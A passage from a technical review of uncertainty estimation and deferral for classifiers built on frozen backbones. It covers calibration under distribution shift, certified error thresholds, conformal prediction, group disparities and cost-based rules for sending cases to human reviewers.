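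The proposed explanation is that the features may stay almost the same when an image loses important information. If cloud hides what distinguishes a car park from a warehouse, for example, the head may still receive nearly the same numbers as before, so its confidence barely drops. A last-layer variance would also change little, because it is computed from the same features. This is close to feature collapse, in which an unfamiliar image gets nearly the same features as a familiar one, except that here both images show the same scene.

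The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Backbones with more rigid features tended to have larger rises in calibration error in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, with a median correlation of 0.39. But only six of these correlations were statistically significant, and they are not independent because they all come from the same 15 trained backbones. The two groups of backbones also differ in architecture, size and training recipe, and the networks trained on ordinary photographs had often seen blurred and recoloured images during training. One satellite backbone, Panopticon, does not fit the pattern. Its features were rigid, with a CKA of 0.79, but it had the fewest confident errors of any backbone in this analysis. Lehmann and colleagues therefore say that rigidity is not sufficient for overconfidence, and that testing whether it is a cause would require backbones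 that differ only in their pretraining images.

A last-layer method can still have something to detect when CKA is high, because CKA subtracts the average of each feature before comparing the arrangements. If cloud moved every image's features by the same amount in the same direction, CKA would still be 1, but a density score would change. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on such signals from the features instead of on confidence, though they have not tested whether it works.

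### Blood cells from another laboratory

Simulated cloud only approximates the changes a system meets in use. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiya (2026) trained linear heads on 15 frozen backbones to recognise five types of white blood cell in photographs from one public collection, then tested the heads on three others. The four collections were made with different scanners, microscopes and preparation methods.

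Within the first collection, the heads had nearly perfect macro-F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.997. Macro-F1 is an average over cell types that penalises both missed cells and false alarms. The scores fell by 34 to 72 per cent on the other collections. Average calibration error rose from 0.004 to 0.35, again because the heads assigned high confidence to wrong predictions.

The trained heads' average negative log-likelihood rose from 0.03 to 3.2. A head that ignored the photograph and gave each of the five types a probability of 20 per cent would do better, scoring 1.61.

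A temperature fitted on the first collection reduced the calibration error on the new collection only from 0.35 to 0.32. The heads were already well calibrated on the first collection, so the fitted temperature was close to 1. A temperature fitted on labelled cells from the new collection reduced the error to 0.07. A laboratory with its own labelled cells can therefore correct most of the calibration error, but this would hardly change which cells it defers first.

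Sharma and Tapadiya traced part of the failure to a shift in the average value of each feature. Re-centring the new laboratory's features on their own average helps if the five cell types are equally common, but it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 in realistic blood samples, where one type (neutrophils) dominates. In those samples, the average reflects the mix of cells as well as the scanner, and re-centring removes both effects.

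Their alternative, which needs no labels, groups cells by the type the head predicts, averages the features within each type, and weights every type equally. It raised macro-F1 by 0.059 on average and lowered calibration error to 0.29, or to 0.25 when combined with the original temperature. That is still about 60 times the error in the first collection.

Pretraining a backbone on a laboratory's images did not guarantee good results there. The pretraining data for DinoBloom, a family of blood-cell backbones, included all three of the new collections. Its largest version ranked first of the 15 backbones on the original collection but tenth on one of the new ones. Sharma and Tapadiya acknowledge that this pretraining exposure makes the comparison between backbones hard to interpret. But pretraining the backbone on images from the other three laboratories was evidently not enough to make up for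 training the head on images from only one.

Both studies rely mostly on softmax confidence, so they only partly test epistemic scores. Lehmann and colleagues used confidence for the abstention test and studied the calibration of the Gaussian-process head. Sharma and Tapadiya's main results cover accuracy and softmax calibration but include no epistemic score or abstention test. The two studies do show that frozen features can lose most of their usefulness under a shift while the head's confidence stays high.

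### Noticing a shift and predicting errors

An epistemic score used for deferral has to help identify which cases the classifier is likely to get wrong, not only detect that the data have changed. Suppose a clinic replaces its camera, the classifier gets 200 of the next 1,000 photographs wrong, and the doctors have time to review 150. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 1,000 photographs. The clinic should then re-test the classifier, but the flags don't help the doctors choose which photographs to review, and 150 picked at random would contain about 30 of the 200 errors.

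*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes a related criticism, that researchers decide whether an input is out of distribution using detectors that measure something else. Uncertainty-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its known labels applies, and feature-based detectors measure whether the input's features are unusual. How much these mismatches matter for deferral depends on the kind of shift.

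If an input belongs to a class the model has never learned, any label the model gives it is wrong, so the system should always defer. In one demonstration, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks received photographs of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance of the features separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. A deferral system relying on that distance would have accepted wrong labels for most of the dogs.

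If only the appearance or source of the input has changed, failing to detect the change may be harmless. The paper also tested BART, a language model, after training it on the Multi-NLI collection to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar examples, the uncertainty scores also accepted more than 95 per cent of examples from a second collection, SNLI. This is a complete failure to detect novelty, but SNLI uses the same task and the same three possible answers. If the model was right about most of the SNLI examples, a good deferral score should have accepted those.

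Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and classifiers are often uncertain about these familiar images too. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Flagging a picture of a cat on a sofa is a false alarm for a novelty detector, but it may be correct for a deferral score, because the label could refer to either object and the classifier may pick the wrong one.

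Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images can make it less accurate on familiar classes whose appearance has changed. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to assign equal probabilities to all classes on a set of outside images, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on the altered familiar classes fell by more than 10 per cent. They argue that developers should usually want a model to cope with images from a new hospital, not just flag them as different. That seems right for a clinic that has tested the model on the new hospital's images.

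Marković and colleagues recorded a case in which novelty detection got worse while accuracy did not. They fine-tuned a whole DINOv3 network on ImageNet and repeatedly tested it on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet classes. Partway through, the network's confidence became worse at distinguishing these from ordinary photographs, and by the end AUROC had fallen from its peak by between 0.028 and 0.073, depending on the head. Over the same period, accuracy and likelihood on the renderings held steady or improved, so a team that watched only the detection score would have thought the model was getting worse.

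Distance from the training data can also mislead. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) illustrates this with a single-input classifier. Suppose a disease is present whenever a measurement is above zero. If the training cases all lie between −1 and 1, the classifier has learned where the boundary is, and a new case at 8 is easy although it is 7 units from the nearest training case. If the training cases all lie below −5 or above 5, the boundary could be almost anywhere between those values. A new case at 0.5 is then close to a guess although it is only 4.5 units from the nearest training case, so a rule that defers by distance alone would defer the easy case first.

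### Direct tests of Bayesian heads

In 2019, before today's frozen backbones, Ovadia and colleagues compared how well the popular methods of the time estimated uncertainty under shift. According to later papers' summaries, deep ensembles did best and variational inference worst, and temperature scaling that worked well on familiar data often failed under even a moderate shift.

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with newer methods and more realistic data. Their image tasks included identifying animals at new camera sites, classifying satellite images from later years, and recognising treatments applied to cells in new laboratory batches. They also tested text classifiers on comments that mention particular demographic groups and on reviews by new reviewers.

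The last-layer Laplace approximation gave mixed results on the image tasks. On images from new camera sites, it was the best calibrated method that uses a single trained network. On the satellite and cell images, it remained overconfident and was clearly less accurate than most other methods. Those datasets have 62 and 1,139 classes, respectively, so averaging over posterior samples could easily change the predicted class. Drawing more samples helped only a little, so Seligmann and colleagues attribute these failures to the approximation itself.

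Text classifiers with a variational last layer were more accurate than those using the other methods, but no better calibrated than those with ordinary training. On the reviews, they were significantly more overconfident. Ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated by a wide margin on the image tasks but did not help on text, perhaps because all members started from the same pretrained weights and ended up similar. The comparison focused on accuracy and calibration, so it does not show how well any of these methods rank errors at a new site.

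More recently, Marković and colleagues designed a filtering head and tested it on frozen features from the largest DINOv3 backbone they used. The table gives FPR@95 (lower is better) for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, with confidence as the score for every head.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Plain head with temperature scaling | Variational head | Filtering head |
|---|---|---|---|
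| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

These are large improvements, and the head was also slightly more accurate on the familiar images. However, the task was novelty detection, so the result does not show whether the head finds its own errors on shifted images. The evidence about epistemic uncertainty is also indirect, because the heads differ in both average weights and variance, and both affect confidence. Marković and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the variance is informative, not as a measurement of it. On CIFAR-100, the filtering head was the best detector of the three but had the worst likelihood on familiar images.

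Their tests of accuracy and likelihood under shift used the fully fine-tuned network rather than one with a frozen backbone. Averaged over four altered versions of ImageNet, accuracy was 84.0 per cent for the filtering head, 83.7 for the variational head and 83.2 for the plain one. Negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 0.696, 0.704 and 0.719 respectively. The filtering head's lead over the variational head was within about one standard deviation on both measures, and on the sketch version it had the worst likelihood of the three. The Bayesian head therefore did no harm on average and probably helped a little, but better average weights could account for much of the gain.

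The clearest evidence of when last-layer variance responds to a harmful shift comes from simulated data. *CLAPS* (2025) uses a last-layer Laplace approximation to help set the width of prediction intervals around a numerical forecast. When a shift in the inputs was visible in the features, the variance rose, the intervals widened, and they contained the true value more often than those of a baseline without the correction. In a second test, the inputs and the correct answers changed a great deal, but the features stayed within the range of the training data. Forecast errors grew, the intervals widened only modestly, and every method in the comparison got worse. Last-layer variance can therefore help under one shift and fail under an equally damaging one, and we cannot tell from the variance alone which shift has happened.

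Better sampling of the head's posterior does not remove this dependence on the features. In *Last Layer Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Vellenga, Steinhauer and colleagues (2025) applied a sampling method that many researchers regard as the gold standard only to the last layer of networks that recognise what a driver is doing or about to do. On a toy problem, sampling the whole network raised the uncertainty in a gap between two groups of observations, but sampling only the last layer barely changed it.

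On the driving videos, Vellenga and colleagues scored how well uncertainty ranked the errors on familiar data, where zero means a random order and higher is better. The plain network scored 0.77, 0.53 and 0.61 on the three datasets. The sampled last layer scored 0.68, 0.66 and 0.41 with the best-performing settings for each random seed, and 0.76, 0.85 and 0.63 with one group of settings for all seeds. The accuracy figures imply that the plain network got only about nine of the second dataset's 117 test clips wrong, so the large differences there rest on very few errors. For unfamiliar data, they removed some manoeuvres from training and tested whether the network was uncertain about them. The sampled layer was competitive with the other last-layer methods, and drawing more samples sometimes helped. A network cannot correctly label a manoeuvre it never learned, so this test is closer to error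 prediction than telling photographs of animals from house numbers. But it does not cover known manoeuvres filmed by a new camera or on unfamiliar roads.

Two other studies measured errors after a shift, with different results. In tests by Postels and colleagues, SNGP ranked errors on corrupted CIFAR images better than softmax entropy did, but its backbone was constrained during training. Mardhani compared a plain head with variational, Laplace and SNGP-style heads on stored RETFound features, without such a constraint, and deferral failed when the data changed to the DDR dataset.

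A last-layer method could also try to learn which shifts cause errors. Slavutsky and Blei keep a trained backbone fixed and let the distribution over the head's weights depend on the new input as well as the training data, whereas an ordinary posterior does not change with a new input. A second network takes the new input's features and a summary of the training features and outputs a mean and variance for the head's weights. They train this network without shifted data by drawing many small random samples from the training set. These samples differ by chance, so each can stand in for a slightly different population.

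Slavutsky and Blei report better accuracy and calibration under shift than existing methods, on simulated and real data. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the small samples include populations that approximate unseen shifts. The approach should work for a hospital whose new patients are older or sicker than its previous ones, because the training set contains some such patients and a random sample can over-represent them. It is less likely to prepare a classifier for a new camera, because none of the training photographs came from that camera.

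## Can a tested threshold make up for an imperfect score?

A tested threshold can keep the error rate among accepted cases below a chosen limit, however poor the score, as long as future cases resemble the labelled ones in the test. But with a poor score, the system may have to defer nearly every case. The limit also applies to accepted cases as a whole, so the classifier can meet it and still do badly on one group of patients.

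### The bound for one threshold

Suppose a clinic fixes a confidence threshold in advance and applies it to labelled photographs that the classifier has not trained on. The classifier accepts n of them and gets k of those wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv turn these counts into an upper limit b on the true error rate by solving

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing from j = 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of n. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. If many clinics did this, the true rate would exceed the computed limit in at most a share δ of them.

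With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 1 per cent, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which requires 299 accepted cases. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995, and each error raises the number needed.

| Errors among accepted cases | Cases needed for a 5% limit | For a 1% limit | For a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
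| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 | 16,959 |

These figures include only accepted cases, so a clinic that defers 40 per cent of its photographs needs about 500 labelled photographs to get 299 accepted ones. If the clinic wants to limit the share of diseased eyes that the classifier calls healthy, only accepted photographs of diseased eyes count. If one in ten accepted photographs shows disease, the clinic needs about 3,000 accepted photographs to get 299 that do.

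The classifier also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 0.5 per cent, the chance of 299 correct answers in a row is only 22 per cent. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to the retinopathy classifier that missed no disease among the 293 APTOS photographs it kept. If the deferral rule was fixed in advance, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the classifier misses disease in at most about 1 per cent of such photographs. This limit does not apply to DDR, where the classifier missed most of the disease.

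### Trying several thresholds

A clinic will usually want to try several thresholds and keep the one that defers the fewest patients. But every extra test is another chance to approve a bad threshold by luck. Suppose 20 thresholds are all slightly too lenient, and the clinic tests each on a separate sample with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing it. The chance of approving at least one is then 64 per cent. If the clinic tests them all on the same sample, the results tend to agree, so the risk is smaller, but it can still be well above 5 per cent.

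Learn then Test, the series of statistical tests from Angelopoulos and colleagues, allows for this:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. Compute a p-value for each threshold. For ordinary errors, this is the probability of seeing so few if the true error rate among accepted cases were exactly the limit α.
3. Approve thresholds with a rule that keeps the chance of any wrong approval below δ. The simplest such rule, the Bonferroni correction, approves a threshold only if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates.

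In this invented example, a clinic has 600 labelled photographs, four candidate thresholds, and sets both α and δ to 5 per cent.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Error rate | p-value | Bonferroni (0.0125) | Fixed sequence (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.002 | approve | approve |
| 0.90 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 0.002 | approve | approve |
| 0.80 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 0.036 | reject | approve |
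| 0.70 | 500 | 22 | 4.4% | 0.31 | reject | stop |

The last column uses fixed-sequence testing, which Angelopoulos and colleagues found much more powerful than Bonferroni in their experiments. The clinic tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, here from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5 per cent, which lets the clinic defer a third of its photographs instead of half. The sequence must start at a threshold that accepts enough cases to pass, because a very strict one may fail for lack of data and end the procedure.

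With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration sample, all approved thresholds simultaneously have true error rates of at most α, so the clinic can pick whichever it prefers.

The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of thresholds tested. With no errors and a 1 per cent error limit, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement from 299 accepted cases for one threshold to 597 for 20 and 986 for 1,000. Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search, which halves the range of possible thresholds at each step. With 5,000 labelled cases, the search takes 13 steps, and each step uses a thirteenth of δ.

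### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. Instead of one answer, it returns a set of possible answers that should usually include the right one. In the common "split" version, the clinic measures how badly the true label fits each of n calibration cases, for example as one minus the probability the classifier gave it. It sorts these misfit values and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new photograph, the prediction set contains every label whose misfit is no larger than that value. If the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, then

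P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new patients. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) emphasises that the guarantee controls only the mean coverage, where coverage is the share of sets that contain the true label. Coverage varies between calibration samples, following a beta distribution around that mean. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests that 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. With 1,000 cases and a 90 per cent target, nearly half of clinics would have true coverage below 90 per cent, but only about 2 per cent would fall below 88 per cent. With 100 cases, about 6 per cent would fall below 85 per cent.

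A clinic could accept a case only when its set contains a single label, and defer the rest. The conformal guarantee does not directly limit the error rate among the accepted cases. If α is 5 per cent and half of the sets have a single label, all the misses could fall in that half, which would make its error rate 10 per cent.

Conformal methods can also target the error rate among accepted cases, but that rate does not always fall as the threshold rises. In the ten-case example at the start, tightening the threshold from 70 to 50 per cent coverage raised the error rate from 14 to 20 per cent. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses how stable the chosen threshold is when the calibration data change, and uses this to bound selective accuracy. Learn then Test does not need this stability analysis because it tests each threshold separately.

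### What a poor score costs

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied their method to plain softmax confidence with δ at 0.1 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with a network that was right about 94 per cent of the time, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 1 per cent while accepting 79 per cent of the test images. With a 2 per cent limit, they could accept only 21 per cent of images on CIFAR-100 and 23 per cent on ImageNet. The error rates measured on separate test images stayed within the computed bounds every time.

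Much of the loss on CIFAR-100 came from the ranking. At a more lenient threshold, the same network accepted 88 per cent of the images with a 24 per cent error rate, so it classified at least 67 per cent of all images correctly. With a perfect ranking, it could have accepted all of those without an error. No real score could achieve that, since some images are ambiguous, but the gap between 21 and 67 per cent leaves room for improvement.

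*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared scores under the same guarantee. The classifier, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, had an error rate of 7.1 per cent, and the target was 5 per cent among accepted images. The distance score measured how far an image's features were from the average for its predicted class. The table shows the share of test images accepted at the certified threshold for each number of labelled calibration images.

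| Score | AUROC for errors | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 71% | 80% | 85% |
| Distance | 0.822 | none | none | 62% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance combined | 0.881 | none | 68% | 81% |

With 1,000 calibration images, the test error rates at the approved thresholds were about 2 per cent, well below the target, because the method corrected for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. That correction also explains why distance failed with 250 images. Certifying a 5 per cent limit at such a strict significance level takes at least 171 accepted images with no errors. The confidence ranking had enough correct answers before its first error, but the distance ranking had an error too near the top.

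No threshold on a useless score would have passed the test here, however many labels Gogulapati collected, because the error rate would have stayed near 7 per cent at every threshold. With a 10 per cent target, a useless score could have passed given enough calibration images, since the classifier's overall error rate was below that, but 1,000 were too few. The classifier got 81 of them wrong, and at such a strict confidence level the upper limit on the error rate from accepting every image is above 10 per cent. The results come from one training run, and the density score is a simple distance that ignores correlations between features, so a better one might improve on them.

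### Last-layer variance in a conformal method

*CLAPS* uses last-layer uncertainty to improve a guarantee's efficiency without changing its validity. The method predicts a number and puts an interval around it. A network learns the prediction μ(x) and a noise variance h²(x), and a last-layer Laplace approximation adds the head's own variance:

v(x) = h²(x) + φᵀSφ

interval = μ(x) ± q √v(x)

To set q, the method divides the actual prediction error in each calibration case by √v and takes the conformal quantile of those ratios. If v were a hundred times too small for every patient, √v would be ten times too small, q would be ten times larger, and the intervals would be the same. If v is wrong for only some patients, the intervals still contain the true value often enough on average, but some are wider than necessary and others too narrow.

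On eight real datasets with a 90 per cent coverage target, adding the last-layer variance made intervals 1.3 per cent narrower on average than using the learned noise alone. Coverage was close to the target either way. The benefit is small, partly because the last-layer variance shrinks as data accumulate and then hardly affects v.

A simulation with one region of sparse training data shows how an average can mislead. Intervals of constant width contained the true value 90 per cent of the time overall, but only 84 per cent in the sparse region. Using learned noise to set the width raised the figure there to 90 per cent, and adding the last-layer variance barely changed it. The learned noise had therefore already widened the intervals there.

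### Groups that the average hides

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested how deferral affects different groups, using five image and text datasets. In each dataset, the classifier could rely on a misleading association. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

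Deferring the least confident cases raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system deferred more cases. On MultiNLI, deferring half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent, while the next-worst group's rose from 77 to 95 per cent. Dropout-based uncertainty gave similar results to softmax confidence.

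Jones and colleagues explain this with a margin, which equals the confidence when the answer is right and the negative of the confidence when it is wrong. A threshold τ removes the cases with margins between −τ and τ. If most of a group's margins are above zero, this usually removes a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers. If most are below zero, it tends to remove a larger share of the correct answers.

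Suppose the margins of 95 per cent of patients follow a Gaussian with mean 1.5, and those of the other 5 per cent follow a Gaussian with mean −0.5, both with standard deviation 1.

| | Error rate with no deferral | Error rate at τ = 1 | Share answered at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 7% | 1% | 70% |
| Minority | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| Everyone | 10% | 3% | 68% |

With enough labelled cases, a clinic could correctly certify this threshold at 5 per cent, even though more than four in five of the answers given to minority patients are wrong.

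Training can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues trained other models to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. These models started with similar accuracy across groups, and deferral then improved the worst group's accuracy on every collection. But this training requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

A clinic can also test the threshold separately on each group. Learn then Test allows this by using the largest of the groups' p-values, so a threshold passes only if it would pass in every group. Finding enough cases is hard. For a 1 per cent limit, each group needs 299 accepted cases without an error, so if one group makes up 5 per cent of accepted cases, the clinic must collect about 6,000 accepted cases in total. The test also cannot protect groups that the clinic did not record.

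### When future cases differ

If the new population differs in a known way, the clinic can reweight its calibration cases. Each case gets the weight

w(x) = how common x is in the new population ÷ how common x was in the old one

Suppose 10 per cent of the calibration patients were over 70, compared with 40 per cent at a new hospital. Each older patient in the calibration data gets a weight of 4, and each of the others gets two-thirds. If the error rate among accepted cases is 6 per cent for older patients and 1 per cent for the rest, and the system accepts both groups equally often, the overall rate rises from 1.5 to 3 per cent. The weighted calibration data would show this increase before the new hospital had labelled any cases.

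Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few cases count heavily. In the example, the 1,000 calibration cases give only about as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a bound whose error term grows in proportion to the largest weight. Reweighting also assumes that, for a given input, each answer is as likely to be right as before. It cannot help with a new camera if the calibration set contains nothing like that camera's photographs.

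In practice the weights usually have to be estimated. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) found that its method still controlled risk with estimated weights under three simulated shifts. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Certify or Refuse*, partly because they also require the system to answer a minimum share of cases. They point out that without this requirement, a system could meet any error limit by deferring almost every case. They prove that if only an upper limit on the weights is known, no amount of data is enough in general to certify that a system meets both the error limit and the minimum share.

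In their simulations of 1,024 settings, the procedure certified a threshold in 583 when given the true weights, but in only eight when the weights were estimated under an assumed model of the shift. It violated neither guarantee in any of these cases, whereas a plug-in method without a formal guarantee produced statistically significant violations in 662 settings. When they calibrated a question-answering system on another collection and tried to certify it on news articles, the procedure certified no threshold. That is the right result when evidence is insufficient, but it leaves the operator without an automated system.

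### Alarms for harmful shift

A clinic that doesn't know whether its patients have changed needs a warning when the old test no longer applies. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes such an alarm for tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled examples together with new cases and predict the missing labels in one pass, without retraining. Half of the 14 test datasets used features from frozen image or text backbones, so the setting is close to a head on a frozen backbone.

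The alarm needs no labels for the new cases. It briefly retrains the network's final part to classify a set of familiar labelled cases correctly while changing its original predictions on a batch of new cases. If the new cases are like the familiar ones, these goals conflict and the loss on the familiar cases stays high. If the new cases are very different, the network can change its predictions on them and still classify the familiar ones correctly, so the loss falls further. The alarm sounds when that loss is unusually low compared with 50 earlier runs on familiar batches.

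If nothing has changed, the false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of earlier runs. With α at 5 per cent and 50 runs, the limit is about 7 per cent. The guarantee does not limit alarms about changes that leave accuracy intact, and such alarms were common. The table averages the published results over seven harmful shifts, where accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven harmless ones.

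| Alarm | Harmful shifts: batches flagged | Harmless shifts: batches correctly ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 95% | 45% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |
| New alarm, TabPFN model | 77% | 47% |
| New alarm, TabICL model | 95% | 57% |

On the better of the two models, the new alarm was no more sensitive to harmful shifts than plain confidence, but it raised fewer needless alarms. The Mahalanobis distance did badly on both measures. The comparison somewhat favours the new alarm because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate for each dataset using examples of the shift it had to detect, though they found that a fixed rate gave similar detection on average.

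The alarm works on batches of 128 cases, so it can't identify which patients to defer. After an alarm, the clinic has to label a fresh sample and test its threshold again, which takes another 299 accepted cases without an error for a 1 per cent limit. Nguyen and colleagues also say the alarm doesn't cover some kinds of change, including a change only in how common each disease is and a change in the right answer for the same input. A certified error rate also doesn't apply to cases from someone trying to defeat the system, because people can manipulate uncertainty scores and deliberately chosen inputs break the assumption behind tested thresholds.

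## Which cases are worth sending to a human reviewer?

A case is worth sending to a human reviewer if the reviewer's decision is expected to cause less harm than the system's, by enough to justify the time and resources the review takes. An uncertainty score estimates only the probability of error. If missing a danger is far worse than raising a false alarm, a prediction of "safe" that is 98 per cent likely to be right can deserve a review while a prediction of "dangerous" that is 70 per cent likely to be right does not. Reviewers' accuracy can also change when they know that the system has deferred to them.

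### The cost rule

Let r be the probability that the system's prediction is wrong, and C the cost of that mistake. Acting on the prediction then costs r × C on average. A review costs c, and a reviewer with accuracy a makes a mistake with probability 1 − a. If the danger is present with probability p, the reviewer's mistake is a miss with probability p and a false alarm otherwise. The system should therefore defer when

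r × C > c + (1 − a) × [ p × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm ]

Yu and colleagues used this rule for their classifier of days when a river is too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, only the review cost of 1 remains on the right-hand side. If the classifier predicts a safe day, it can only be wrong by missing a warm one, so it should defer when r is above 1/100, or 0.01. If it predicts a warm day, the only possible mistake is a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3, or about 0.33.

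| Prediction | Probability of error | Average cost of acting on it | Cost of a perfect review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 | act |
| Safe | 0.02 | 2 | 1 | defer |
| Warm | 0.30 | 0.9 | 1 | act |
| Warm | 0.40 | 1.2 | 1 | defer |

No single threshold on the probability of error gives the correct choice in all four cases, because any threshold low enough to defer the safe prediction at 0.02 also defers the warm prediction at 0.30.

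If the reviewer is right 95 per cent of the time, the threshold for reviewing safe predictions rises only to 0.012, but reviewing a warm prediction is never worthwhile. Even if the prediction is a coin toss, acting on it costs 1.5 on average, while a review costs about 3.6 because the reviewer will sometimes dismiss a true warning. No review of a warm prediction is worthwhile unless the reviewer is right more than 99 per cent of the time. This assumes that reviewers are equally likely to err on warm and safe days.

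### Why a threshold of 0.01 is hard to use

A threshold as low as 0.01 requires accurate small probabilities as well as a good ranking. Suppose a model halves every probability of error. The order of the cases and the AUROC stay the same, but a "safe" prediction with a true error probability of 0.018 gets an estimate of 0.009. The system therefore acts on it, with an expected loss of 1.8 instead of the 1 for a review. Calibration error would barely reflect this error, because the gap between the two probabilities is less than one percentage point.

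Such small probabilities are also hard to learn from data. The chance of seeing no errors in 100 days is 13 per cent if the true error probability is 0.02 per day, and 61 per cent if it is 0.005. A hundred days without an error are therefore not enough to tell whether the true probability is above or below the threshold. Yu and colleagues fitted their error model to 1,195 labelled days, about 98 of which had errors, and they acknowledge that they would need a longer record to estimate risks near 0.01. Choosing a threshold directly on labelled cases avoids the need for true probabilities, but it also takes many cases.

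### Better ranking at a higher cost

The river classifier is an ensemble of decision trees that uses weather and river-flow measurements, so it can test the logic of deferral but not the quality of neural features. Yu and colleagues fitted a second model to predict the classifier's errors from six groups of signals, including confidence, disagreement within the ensemble and distance from the training data. On 1,208 test days, this model ranked errors slightly better than confidence did (AUROC 0.889 versus 0.869) but led to higher costs.

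| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always act, predicting "warm" above a probability of 0.5 | 0% | about 2.6 |
| Always act, with that cut-off adjusted for costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Defer using the six-signal model | 44% | 0.567 |
| Defer using plain confidence | 31% | 0.416 |

Yu and colleagues report a 78.4 per cent saving for the six-signal model. Lowering the probability threshold for predicting a warm day would have achieved most of that saving without a reviewer. Compared with this change, the six-signal model saved another 0.03 per day by sending 44 per cent of days to a reviewer.

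The study is only weak evidence that confidence is the better score. Each missed warm day adds 0.083 to the daily cost, so two more misses under the confidence policy would have reversed the ranking of the two deferral policies. The six-signal model also had a lower cost than plain confidence on six of 12 other classifiers. With a deliberately overconfident classifier, it reduced the cost from 1.478 to 0.566.

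Yu and colleagues then tested the classifier at ten other river stations, where it was wrong on between 34 and 83 per cent of days. Their method includes a gate that assigns an error probability of at least 50 per cent to any day far from the training data. The gate flagged every day at every station, which amounts to reviewing everything. With a perfect reviewer, reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but it makes the classifier unnecessary. When the reviewer was 95 per cent accurate and had to review exactly half the days, the full method had a cost of 1.773 per day, almost the same as plain confidence at 1.778, compared with 1.865 for acting on every prediction.

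### The same score under different rules

The deferral rule can also matter when all errors are equally serious. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) combined two uncertainty estimates with three deferral rules on the task of labeling each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background. One is a last-layer estimate, the mutual information from dropout just before the final layer. The other, test-time augmentation, flips and rotates the photograph and measures how much the predictions change.

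The first rule applies one threshold to all images, and the second defers the same share of pixels in each image. The third multiplies the uncertainty u by a measure of how close the prediction is to a coin toss:

s = u × (1 − 2|p − 0.5|)

Maganti reports error rates among accepted pixels. The table converts them into the approximate share of all errors that each rule deferred.

| Uncertainty estimate | Rule | Pixels deferred | Errors deferred |
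|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer dropout | One threshold | 33% | 51% |
| Last-layer dropout | Same share per image | 25% | 57% |
| Last-layer dropout | Weighted by confidence | 11% | 54% |
| Test-time augmentation | One threshold | 13% | 61% |
| Test-time augmentation | Same share per image | 25% | 85% |
| Test-time augmentation | Weighted by confidence | 12% | 60% |

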